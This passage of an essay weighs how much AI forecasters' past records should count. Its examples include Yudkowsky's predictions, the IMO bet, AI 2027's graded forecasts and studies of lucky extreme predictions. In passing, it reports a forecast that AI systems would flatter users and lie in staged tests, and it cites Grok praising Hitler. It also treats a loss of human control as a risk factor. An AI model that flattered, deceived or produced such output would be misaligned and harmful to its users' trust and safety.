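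The list also leaves out Yudkowsky's most important success, taking the danger of AI seriously long before most researchers did. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Ngo thinks most people without embarrassing predictions never made bold ones. He agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thinks Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to take his ideas seriously, even if readers shouldn't adopt his exact probabilities.

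Garfinkel replied to a similar point by imagining someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though not to anywhere near 50 percent. The person would have noticed a real danger early, but 50 percent could still have been far too high. Likewise, the fact that many researchers now worry about AI is good evidence that Yudkowsky found an important problem, but much weaker evidence that the chance of extinction is 99 percent rather than 5 percent.

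### The olympiad bet

One of Yudkowsky's more recent forecasts came from a discussion in late 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists Yudkowsky's probability as at least 16 percent and Christiano's as at most 8 percent. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which depended on either man acknowledging the result, resolved to yes that December.

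| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a gold medal | 16% | 8% |
| Squared gap, given that AI won gold | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Squared gap if AI had not won gold | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought a gold medal was unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Christiano had agreed in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. A reader who had trusted the two men equally could then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both had expected that result. Christiano later said it would also be reasonable to change one's mind much less, since neither had thought about the question for long.

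Yudkowsky's 16 percent was also closer than the forecasts of either group in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But he may have won mainly because he shared a view that was already common among people who build AI systems. One reader told Christiano that most people working in deep learning would probably go higher than 16 percent, and another said 30 percent.

Luck probably helped too. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the two systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had noted beforehand that, with four olympiads to choose from, at least one was fairly likely to have an easy set of problems. He had separately given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest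 problem in any of those years, and in 2025 neither system did.

The nanotechnology forecast would have been a poor guide to this bet. A reader who halved Yudkowsky's estimate because of it would have arrived at 8 percent, the same as Christiano and further from the truth. However, the bet doesn't refute Garfinkel's main criticism, that Yudkowsky is too sure of dramatic outcomes. A 16 percent forecast is not a confident one, so it is little evidence of how often he is right when he says 99 percent.

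### The people who took AI seriously in 2015

Matthews once dismissed worries about AI but now trusts a whole community because of its track record. He met some of its members in 2015, when he was a journalist, at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, so he has a professional connection to the people he praises.

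Matthews names three people he met there: Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their careers show that they were right to think AI would matter, but he admits he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and people who became important are easier to remember. Two of the three hadn't yet started working on AI safety full-time. In 2015, they shared an openness to the idea that AI could improve quickly and change society. This view was sensible, but it included no date or probability that anyone could score.

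The group was varied, with Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares and Elon Musk all on the conference's main panel. Trusting the people who took AI seriously in 2015 would therefore mean trusting Musk too, despite his many missed deadlines.

Matthews also cites the Extropians, a group of futurists active in the 1990s, as a counterexample in which speculation about future technology went badly wrong. The two communities overlapped. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were discussing superintelligent AI on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998, around when Yudkowsky was predicting disaster from nanotechnology. The same people, reasoning in a similar way, were too early or wrong about some technologies but right that AI would be important.

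People who take every potentially revolutionary technology seriously will be among the first to notice the one that succeeds. To learn whether the early believers in AI had good judgment, we would need to know how many other technologies they expected to transform the world by now. Matthews's essay can't show this because it starts from the technology that succeeded.

Matthews's case is stronger for dated forecasts about AI. He points to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who come from the same community and whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. But both were among more than 400 participants in the AI Digest survey, a few of whom would have done very well by luck, and Matthews chose these two after the results were known.

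Staff of AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization that worries about rapid AI progress, also did well in that survey. It reports that of 413 people on the leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. If the ranking were pure luck, three people named in advance would all finish in the top tenth only about once in a thousand tries. But the organization listed only staff who agreed to share their names, so colleagues with worse scores could be missing. Another member of its staff chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. The results are still good evidence that these three could forecast AI a year ahead. As their organization's worries would suggest, all three expected too much progress on their worst questions, which were SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

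### Leopold Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very fast progress. Matthews says that most of its predictions have turned out right so far. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews expects the total to be 25 to 35 percent higher, though few people in 2024 would have thought the projection too low.

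Aschenbrenner was less accurate about how widely the technology would spread. He expected openly available models to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only a few months behind the leading American ones. Defenders of the essay reply that the best models are still private, so the prediction was only partly wrong. The disagreement matters because much of his advice about competing with China assumed that secrecy would preserve a large lead. The deadlines for his most dramatic claims, such as AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and superintelligence soon after, have not yet passed.

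*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop until it far surpasses humans at the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
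| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72 percent, about a fifth of the 13-point rise the scenario had predicted. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Combining these and other measures, the authors estimated that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

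That figure depends on how they combined the measures. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. They reported the lower figure because they considered computing power a less direct measure of progress. Later in 2026, with more data and some changes to the list, they raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

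In the scenario, AI takes over programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress continues at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves that event to the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives a year later in the scenario, moves to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power to slow, so their adjusted dates were later, at mid-2028 and mid-2030. A 35 percent error in early speed therefore moves the forecast by only a year or two, assuming the rest of the scenario is right.

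Two forecasts for 2026 have had very different results. The scenario gave its leading company annualized revenue of $55 billion by 2026. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so at least one had $50 billion or more. In a forecasting model run at the scenario's speed, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 120 hours, or about three working weeks, with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic's Mythos model in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which would have to double more than five times by the end of December to reach 120 hours.

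The LEAP panel's forecast for the same date, about three and a half hours, seems to have been too low, and the scenario's far too high. Either could look like the better forecaster, depending on the deadline or measure chosen.

AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and some were easy to get right. For example, its scenario described companies training models to follow a written list of rules, which the group admits was already happening when it published. Still, the group deserves credit for including enough numbers for outsiders to check. It also didn't treat the scenario as a promise. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, two years later than in the scenario, and a colleague's was in the early 2030s.

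### Why a good record on capability doesn't settle the risk

*AI 2027* was more accurate about revenue than about its main programming benchmark, whereas the AI Digest respondents did better on benchmarks. Forecasts of abilities and revenue can at least be checked within a year or two. The risk of catastrophe also depends on questions that can't be settled with benchmark scores.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one by the chance that people would then lose control of it. Both put the first chance at 80 percent, but one puts the second at 5 percent and the other at 95 percent. Their estimates of catastrophe are 4 percent and 76 percent. They could make the same correct predictions about every test of AI's abilities and still disagree as much about the danger.

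A result on capability can still change someone's view of the larger question if they explain the connection beforehand. Before the olympiad, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI, from 30 to 50 percent, and of AI that transforms the economy by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. He added that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and failed the hardest problems, as it did. Few commentators have said so clearly what would change their minds, so others argue about what each new result means for the risk.

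Predictions about how AI systems behave bear more directly on risk, but they are hard to score. *AI 2027* predicted that in late 2025 AI systems would still flatter users and lie in some staged tests, but that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project calls this a possible counterexample but didn't mark the prediction wrong, because the prediction covered only unprovoked incidents and users had provoked some of Grok's behavior.

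## How much weight should a past record get?

A good record on one technology is some evidence that a person will judge another well, but usually weaker than it looks. Part of any record is luck, and some of the skill behind it may not apply to the new technology. A short formula accounts for both.

### Estimating skill in a new subject

Suppose a forecaster scores x standard deviations above average on technology A. (On a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average beats about 98 percent of people.) Let ρ be the reliability of the scores and r the correlation between people's true skill on A and their true skill on technology B.

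The first step is to allow for luck. If a forecaster scores x standard deviations above average, and skill accounts for a share ρ of the variance in scores, the best guess is that skill accounts for ρx of that lead. But skill varies less than scores do, because scores also include luck. The standard deviation of skill is only √ρ times that of scores, so the forecaster's estimated skill is ρx/√ρ, or √ρ·x, standard deviations above average.

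The second step is to multiply by r, because only some of the skill carries over:

expected skill on B = r√ρ·x

Pulling an estimate toward the average like this is called shrinkage. The formula assumes that luck on A is unrelated to skill on B.

Suppose r is 0.5 and a forecaster correctly answers one yes-or-no question that only one person in five got right, which gives an x of 2. If one question has a reliability of 0.02, the forecaster's expected skill on B is 0.5 × √0.02 × 2, or about 0.14 standard deviations above average.

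Longer records are more reliable. If each question has reliability ρ₁, a record of k similar questions has reliability kρ₁/(1 + (k − 1)ρ₁). With ρ₁ = 0.02, a record of a hundred questions has reliability 2/2.98, or about 0.67, and the estimate rises to 0.82. The table also shows a lower value of r, which might be appropriate when switching to a different kind of question.

| Questions in the record | Reliability | Expected skill on B if r = 0.5 | Expected skill on B if r = 0.2 |
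|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If skill follows a bell curve and r is 0.5, the forecaster with one correct call has about a 56 percent chance of being better than average on B. With a hundred questions, the chance is about 82 percent. More questions can't raise it above 88 percent, because they remove luck but don't make the two subjects more alike.

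These inputs are illustrative. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied had an internal consistency of 0.88 over about 121 questions, which implies a reliability of nearly 0.06 per question. Using that figure would raise the estimate for one call from 0.14 to 0.24. r is much less certain. Tetlock's study of experts gives some support for an r of 0.5 between two political subjects, but nobody has measured r between crypto and AI.

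The same formula applies to mistakes. If four in five commentators misjudged crypto, a person who did so is half a standard deviation below average on that question, and their expected skill on AI falls by about 0.04. If four in five got it right, the drop is 0.14. A mistake that most commentators made is therefore hardly a reason to distrust a person on AI.

### How many people were guessing?

If 1,000 people predict five yes-or-no outcomes by flipping coins, about 31 will get all five right (1,000 × (1/2)⁵ = 31.25). About 31 others will get all five wrong, and their opponents can cite that record as a reason nobody should trust them.

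A perfect record is still evidence of skill if some of the 1,000 are skilled. Suppose 50 of them get each call right 70 percent of the time, while the other 950 guess. About 8 of the skilled people and 30 of the guessers will have perfect records. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled from 5 percent to 22 percent, but most people with one were just lucky.

The formula for expected skill already allows for this kind of luck, as long as the score covers everything the person predicted. It doesn't help with a record that lists only successes. Someone who makes 20 predictions by flipping a coin will get about ten right and can then publish only those. Readers can't correct for the wrong predictions unless they know about them.

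Forecasters have good reasons to publicize their correct predictions, but other people have little reason to collect the wrong ones. The economist Steven Levitt told the podcast Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. She talked a lot about the two crashes, and he had to remind her of the other 13 years.

### When a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign

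Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this result from a mathematical model and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. The result matters because audiences are most impressed by people who foresaw something almost nobody else did.

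Every six months the newspaper asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used seven of these surveys, from July 2002 to July 2005. According to *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011), they defined an outcome as extreme if it was 20 percent above or below the average prediction. They checked whether the economists who foresaw the most extreme outcomes were also the most accurate overall.

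In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell reported that forecasters who correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record of all, missing by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. The economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

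One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his inflation forecast when most others expected low inflation. He was right and came first in the last survey Denrell and Fang studied. In the two before it, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to a few signals predict them more often, and so are more likely to be right about one. Suppose that 5 of 100 new products become huge hits. A careful forecaster predicts only one hit, correctly, and misses the other four. A bold forecaster predicts 30 hits and is right about four. The bold forecaster has more successes to talk about, but was wrong about 27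 products, while the careful one was wrong about four.

The bold forecaster may still be worth listening to. About 13 percent of their picks became hits, compared with 5 percent of all the products. An investor who earns fifty times the stake on each hit would pay for such a list. Denrell goes too far in saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", since they can come from someone good at finding candidates. But anyone who treated each pick as a likely hit would be wrong most of the time.

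The survey results are also weaker evidence than they first appear. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations points out that they cover only three years, and argues that the main correlation, 0.53 between a forecaster's share of correct extreme forecasts and their average error, is partly built into the measure. People who often stray far from the average will tend to have both more extreme hits and bigger errors. This is a fair objection to treating the correlation as a discovery about economists, but it also explains why an extreme hit is poor evidence of skill. A reader can't judge whether a hit is impressive without knowing how many extreme forecasts the person made.

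The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of the coming housing crash and recession. Keohane lists several of his later predictions that failed, including one that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009. Oil ended that year just under $80. Like Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures, Keohane's list is selective, so it can't show how accurate Roubini is overall.

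Judging forecasters only on dramatic events can make a terrible one look like the best. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable and partly random. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part and used it. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average. The third, an "extremist", had the same information as the ideal forecaster but always added a large fixed amount to its forecasts. The table shows their average squared errors.

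| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist did about ten times worse than the ideal forecaster overall, but better on the most extreme outcomes. This happens only when outcomes are fairly hard to predict; otherwise, the ideal forecaster does better on the extreme outcomes too.

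Asking who foresaw the crypto crash favors people who are always predicting crashes. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping cases by what people forecast, instead of by what happened, avoids this problem. It is therefore better to ask how often a crash followed when a given person predicted one.

### People who always give the same answer

Some commentators give much the same forecast for every technology. Suppose that 80 percent of hyped technologies miss their deadlines. A skeptic who always predicts a missed deadline will be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the technologies, while a booster who always predicts success will be right 20 percent of the time.

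The table compares them with a third commentator who can partly tell good projects from bad ones, and who says "yes" to 60 percent of the projects that succeed and 10 percent of those that fail. The last column subtracts the second percentage from the first, as a simple measure of discrimination.

| Commentator | Correct if 20 of 100 succeed | Correct if 80 of 100 succeed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
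| Always says "no" | 80 | 20 | 0 points |
| Always says "yes" | 20 | 80 | 0 points |
| Tells some projects apart | 84 | 66 | 50 points |

In the first field, the third commentator gets only four more predictions in a hundred right than the skeptic, so their records look almost equally good. In the second field, the skeptic and the booster trade places, as in the earlier example with four companies.

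A constant answer is also useless as advice. When the skeptic says "no" to a new project, its chance of success stays at the base rate of 20 percent. When the third commentator says "yes", the chance rises to 60 percent, because 12 of the 20 projects that get a "yes" succeed, and a "no" lowers it to 10 percent.

People who doubt every new technology can still be right for a good reason, if they know that most hyped technologies are late. But a reader who knows this base rate can apply it without consulting them. If AI products miss their deadlines less often than earlier products did, the reader can't learn that from either the skeptics' record or the old base rate.

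The best way to tell whether a commentator takes the same stance on every technology is to look for exceptions, so their most informative forecasts are usually the ones that go against their reputation. A crypto critic who rightly praised other new technologies has shown some ability to judge them case by case, as has an AI enthusiast who correctly predicted that a popular product would fail.

### How an outsider can recognize an expert

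Philosophers have asked a similar question about experts in general. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could use five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each one
- credentials and other experts' opinions of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have about which experts to trust. But if novices don't know enough to answer a field's questions, how can they tell which expert answered correctly? He replies that a question that is hard now can become easy later. Most people in 2001 couldn't have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. An expert who is repeatedly right about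 such things must know something that other people don't.

Lucky guesses are less of a problem when a question has many possible answers. A doctor who picks a medicine that works, out of tens of thousands, is unlikely to have guessed. Similarly, a correct detailed forecast about technology is better evidence of skill than a correct yes-or-no call. The chance of guessing the answers to five questions is 1 in 100,000 if each has ten equally likely answers, compared with 1 in 32 if each has two.

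Goldman's argument supports trusting an astronomer about the next eclipse, which is the same kind of question as the last one, but not about the stock market. He also admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, which is especially true of long-range forecasts. Overcoming Bias' *On Futurism* calculates that a person could complete three rounds of twenty-year forecasts in a lifetime, with results at ages 40, 60 and 80. But it predicts that people would mostly ignore even that record unless the forecaster was already famous for something else.

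When an expert's only record is from a different field, other kinds of evidence, such as financial interests, can be more useful. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. An AI executive's financial interest is likewise a direct reason for caution about the company's promises.

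People disagree about how large r is likely to be. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests that you could find good economists without learning economics by looking for those who believed that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when that idea was unpopular. The argument is that someone who can find the truth among competing claims in archaeology should be able to do it in economics too.

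This is a reasonable argument that r is above zero. But the method would also find economists who like unpopular theories in general, so a reader would need to check what else those economists believed.

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, is much more doubtful that skill carries over. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a brilliant chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found that they didn't work as promised. Ballantyne expects people who judge matters outside their field to say that their skills transfer. He replies that a good record in their own field doesn't show this, and that they should have to show it in the new one, just as a classical pianist who claims to play bebop should have to play some.

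His evidence comes from research on learning. In one study, children in Brazil could do arithmetic while selling food in the street but couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In another, researchers told students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, because they applied a familiar method where it made no sense.

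Skills do carry over when two tasks have the same underlying structure. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and some of them first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. Forecasting skill should carry over similarly between two technologies with the same bottleneck.

Most of these experiments involved people learning a task, not experienced forecasters, so they can't provide a value for r. Ballantyne's conclusion is also hard to apply to AI, because many important questions about AI require knowledge from several fields. To predict how many office jobs AI will replace, a person should understand both AI systems and labor markets, and few people are experts on both. Ballantyne recommends that people learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or be less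 confident in their opinions.

Ballantyne objects only to confident opinions on subjects outside one's field, and accepts that people may investigate them. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* describes the essay more broadly, as an argument for staying in one's lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Those boundaries are hard to draw for AI, since computer scientists, economists and philosophers can all claim some of the same questions. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize, but that they also need to judge well when to defer and to whom. Readers can look for this judgment, and a crypto critic who engages seriously with what AI researchers have found deserves more trust on AI than one who ignores their findings.

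### Should people judge the arguments instead?

Some people think nobody should bring up a speaker's record when the speaker has given reasons that others can check. The strongest argument for this view is that a record is only indirect evidence. It helps a reader guess whether an argument is likely to be good, but adds nothing once the reader knows that the premises are true and the conclusion follows. For example, Timothy B. Lee found that days were missing from Zitron's spreadsheet, which was a mistake whether or not Zitron had been right about crypto.

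The usual reply is that most people lack the time or knowledge to check arguments about AI for themselves. Someone with one free evening can't learn enough about machine learning to decide whether progress will slow down. Watching two experts debate helps only a little. Goldman suggests that an expert who answers every objection, while the opponent leaves some unanswered, may well know more. But he warns that a quick, smooth answer can just mean the speaker is a practiced debater.

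How much the record should matter depends on how well the reader can judge the arguments. Suppose a lay reader picks the correct side of a technical dispute 60 percent of the time by judging the arguments, and would pick it 55 percent of the time by relying only on the speakers' records. The odds of being correct are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the first method and 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, for the second. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, the reader can multiply these odds when the methods agree, and their shared choice has about a 65 percent chance of being correct. When they conflict, the reader divides 1.5 by 1.22, and the side the reader chose from the arguments has about a 55 percent chance.

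A specialist who picks the correct side 95 percent of the time can practically ignore track records, because that chance falls only to 94 percent when the records favor the other side. But for a layperson, a long and relevant record could matter more than the arguments. If records picked the correct side 65 percent of the time, a layperson should go with the records when they conflict with the layperson's own judgment of the arguments.

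Forecasts are also harder to check than a spreadsheet, because people can agree on the facts and still give very different probabilities. A record of overconfidence, such as the one Garfinkel attributes to Yudkowsky, is relevant to how literally readers should take a forecaster's probabilities, even if they find the reasoning persuasive. But some people have to keep checking the arguments, because if everyone relied on records, nobody would notice when a forecaster with an excellent record made a mistake.

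### How to score a commentator fairly

A reader who wants to use someone's record can avoid most of these problems by taking a few steps in order:

1. Choose the material before looking at it, such as everything the commentator published in two particular years or thirty articles picked at random. Don't search for their best or worst predictions.
2. List every prediction that could turn out to be wrong, with its deadline, before checking what happened. Leave out vague ones. Tetlock told Freakonomics that people take "could" to mean anything from a 1 percent to a 60 percent chance.
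3. Keep all the misses. Report unclear cases separately, so that others can see how much the score depends on them.
4. Sort the predictions by which of the five kinds of question they answer and by how far ahead they look. Treat several predictions that depend on the same event as one.
5. Compare the results with a simple rule chosen in advance, such as "every product will be late". If possible, also compare them with other people's predictions on the same questions.

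It is best if the person doing the grading has no stake in the result and doesn't know who made each prediction.

An invented example shows why the last two steps matter. A crypto critic has made 40 clear predictions and got 30 right. The simple rule is that every company will fail and no technology will work by its deadline.

| Kind of prediction | Number | Critic correct | Simple rule correct |
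|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company fail? | 24 | 21 | 20 |
| Will the technology work by its deadline? | 16 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **30** | **30** |

The critic did no better than the rule overall. Its small lead on companies could easily be luck, and it did slightly worse than the rule on technology.

Suppose the critic's score on companies was one standard deviation above the average for other commentators. With a reliability of 0.02 per question, a score based on 24 questions has a reliability of about 0.33. If r is 0.5 for predicting which AI companies will fail, the critic's expected skill on that subject is 0.5 × √0.33 × 1, or about 0.29 standard deviations above average. If r is only 0.2 for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, the estimate is 0.11, slightly less than the 0.14 for a single call that only one person in five got right.
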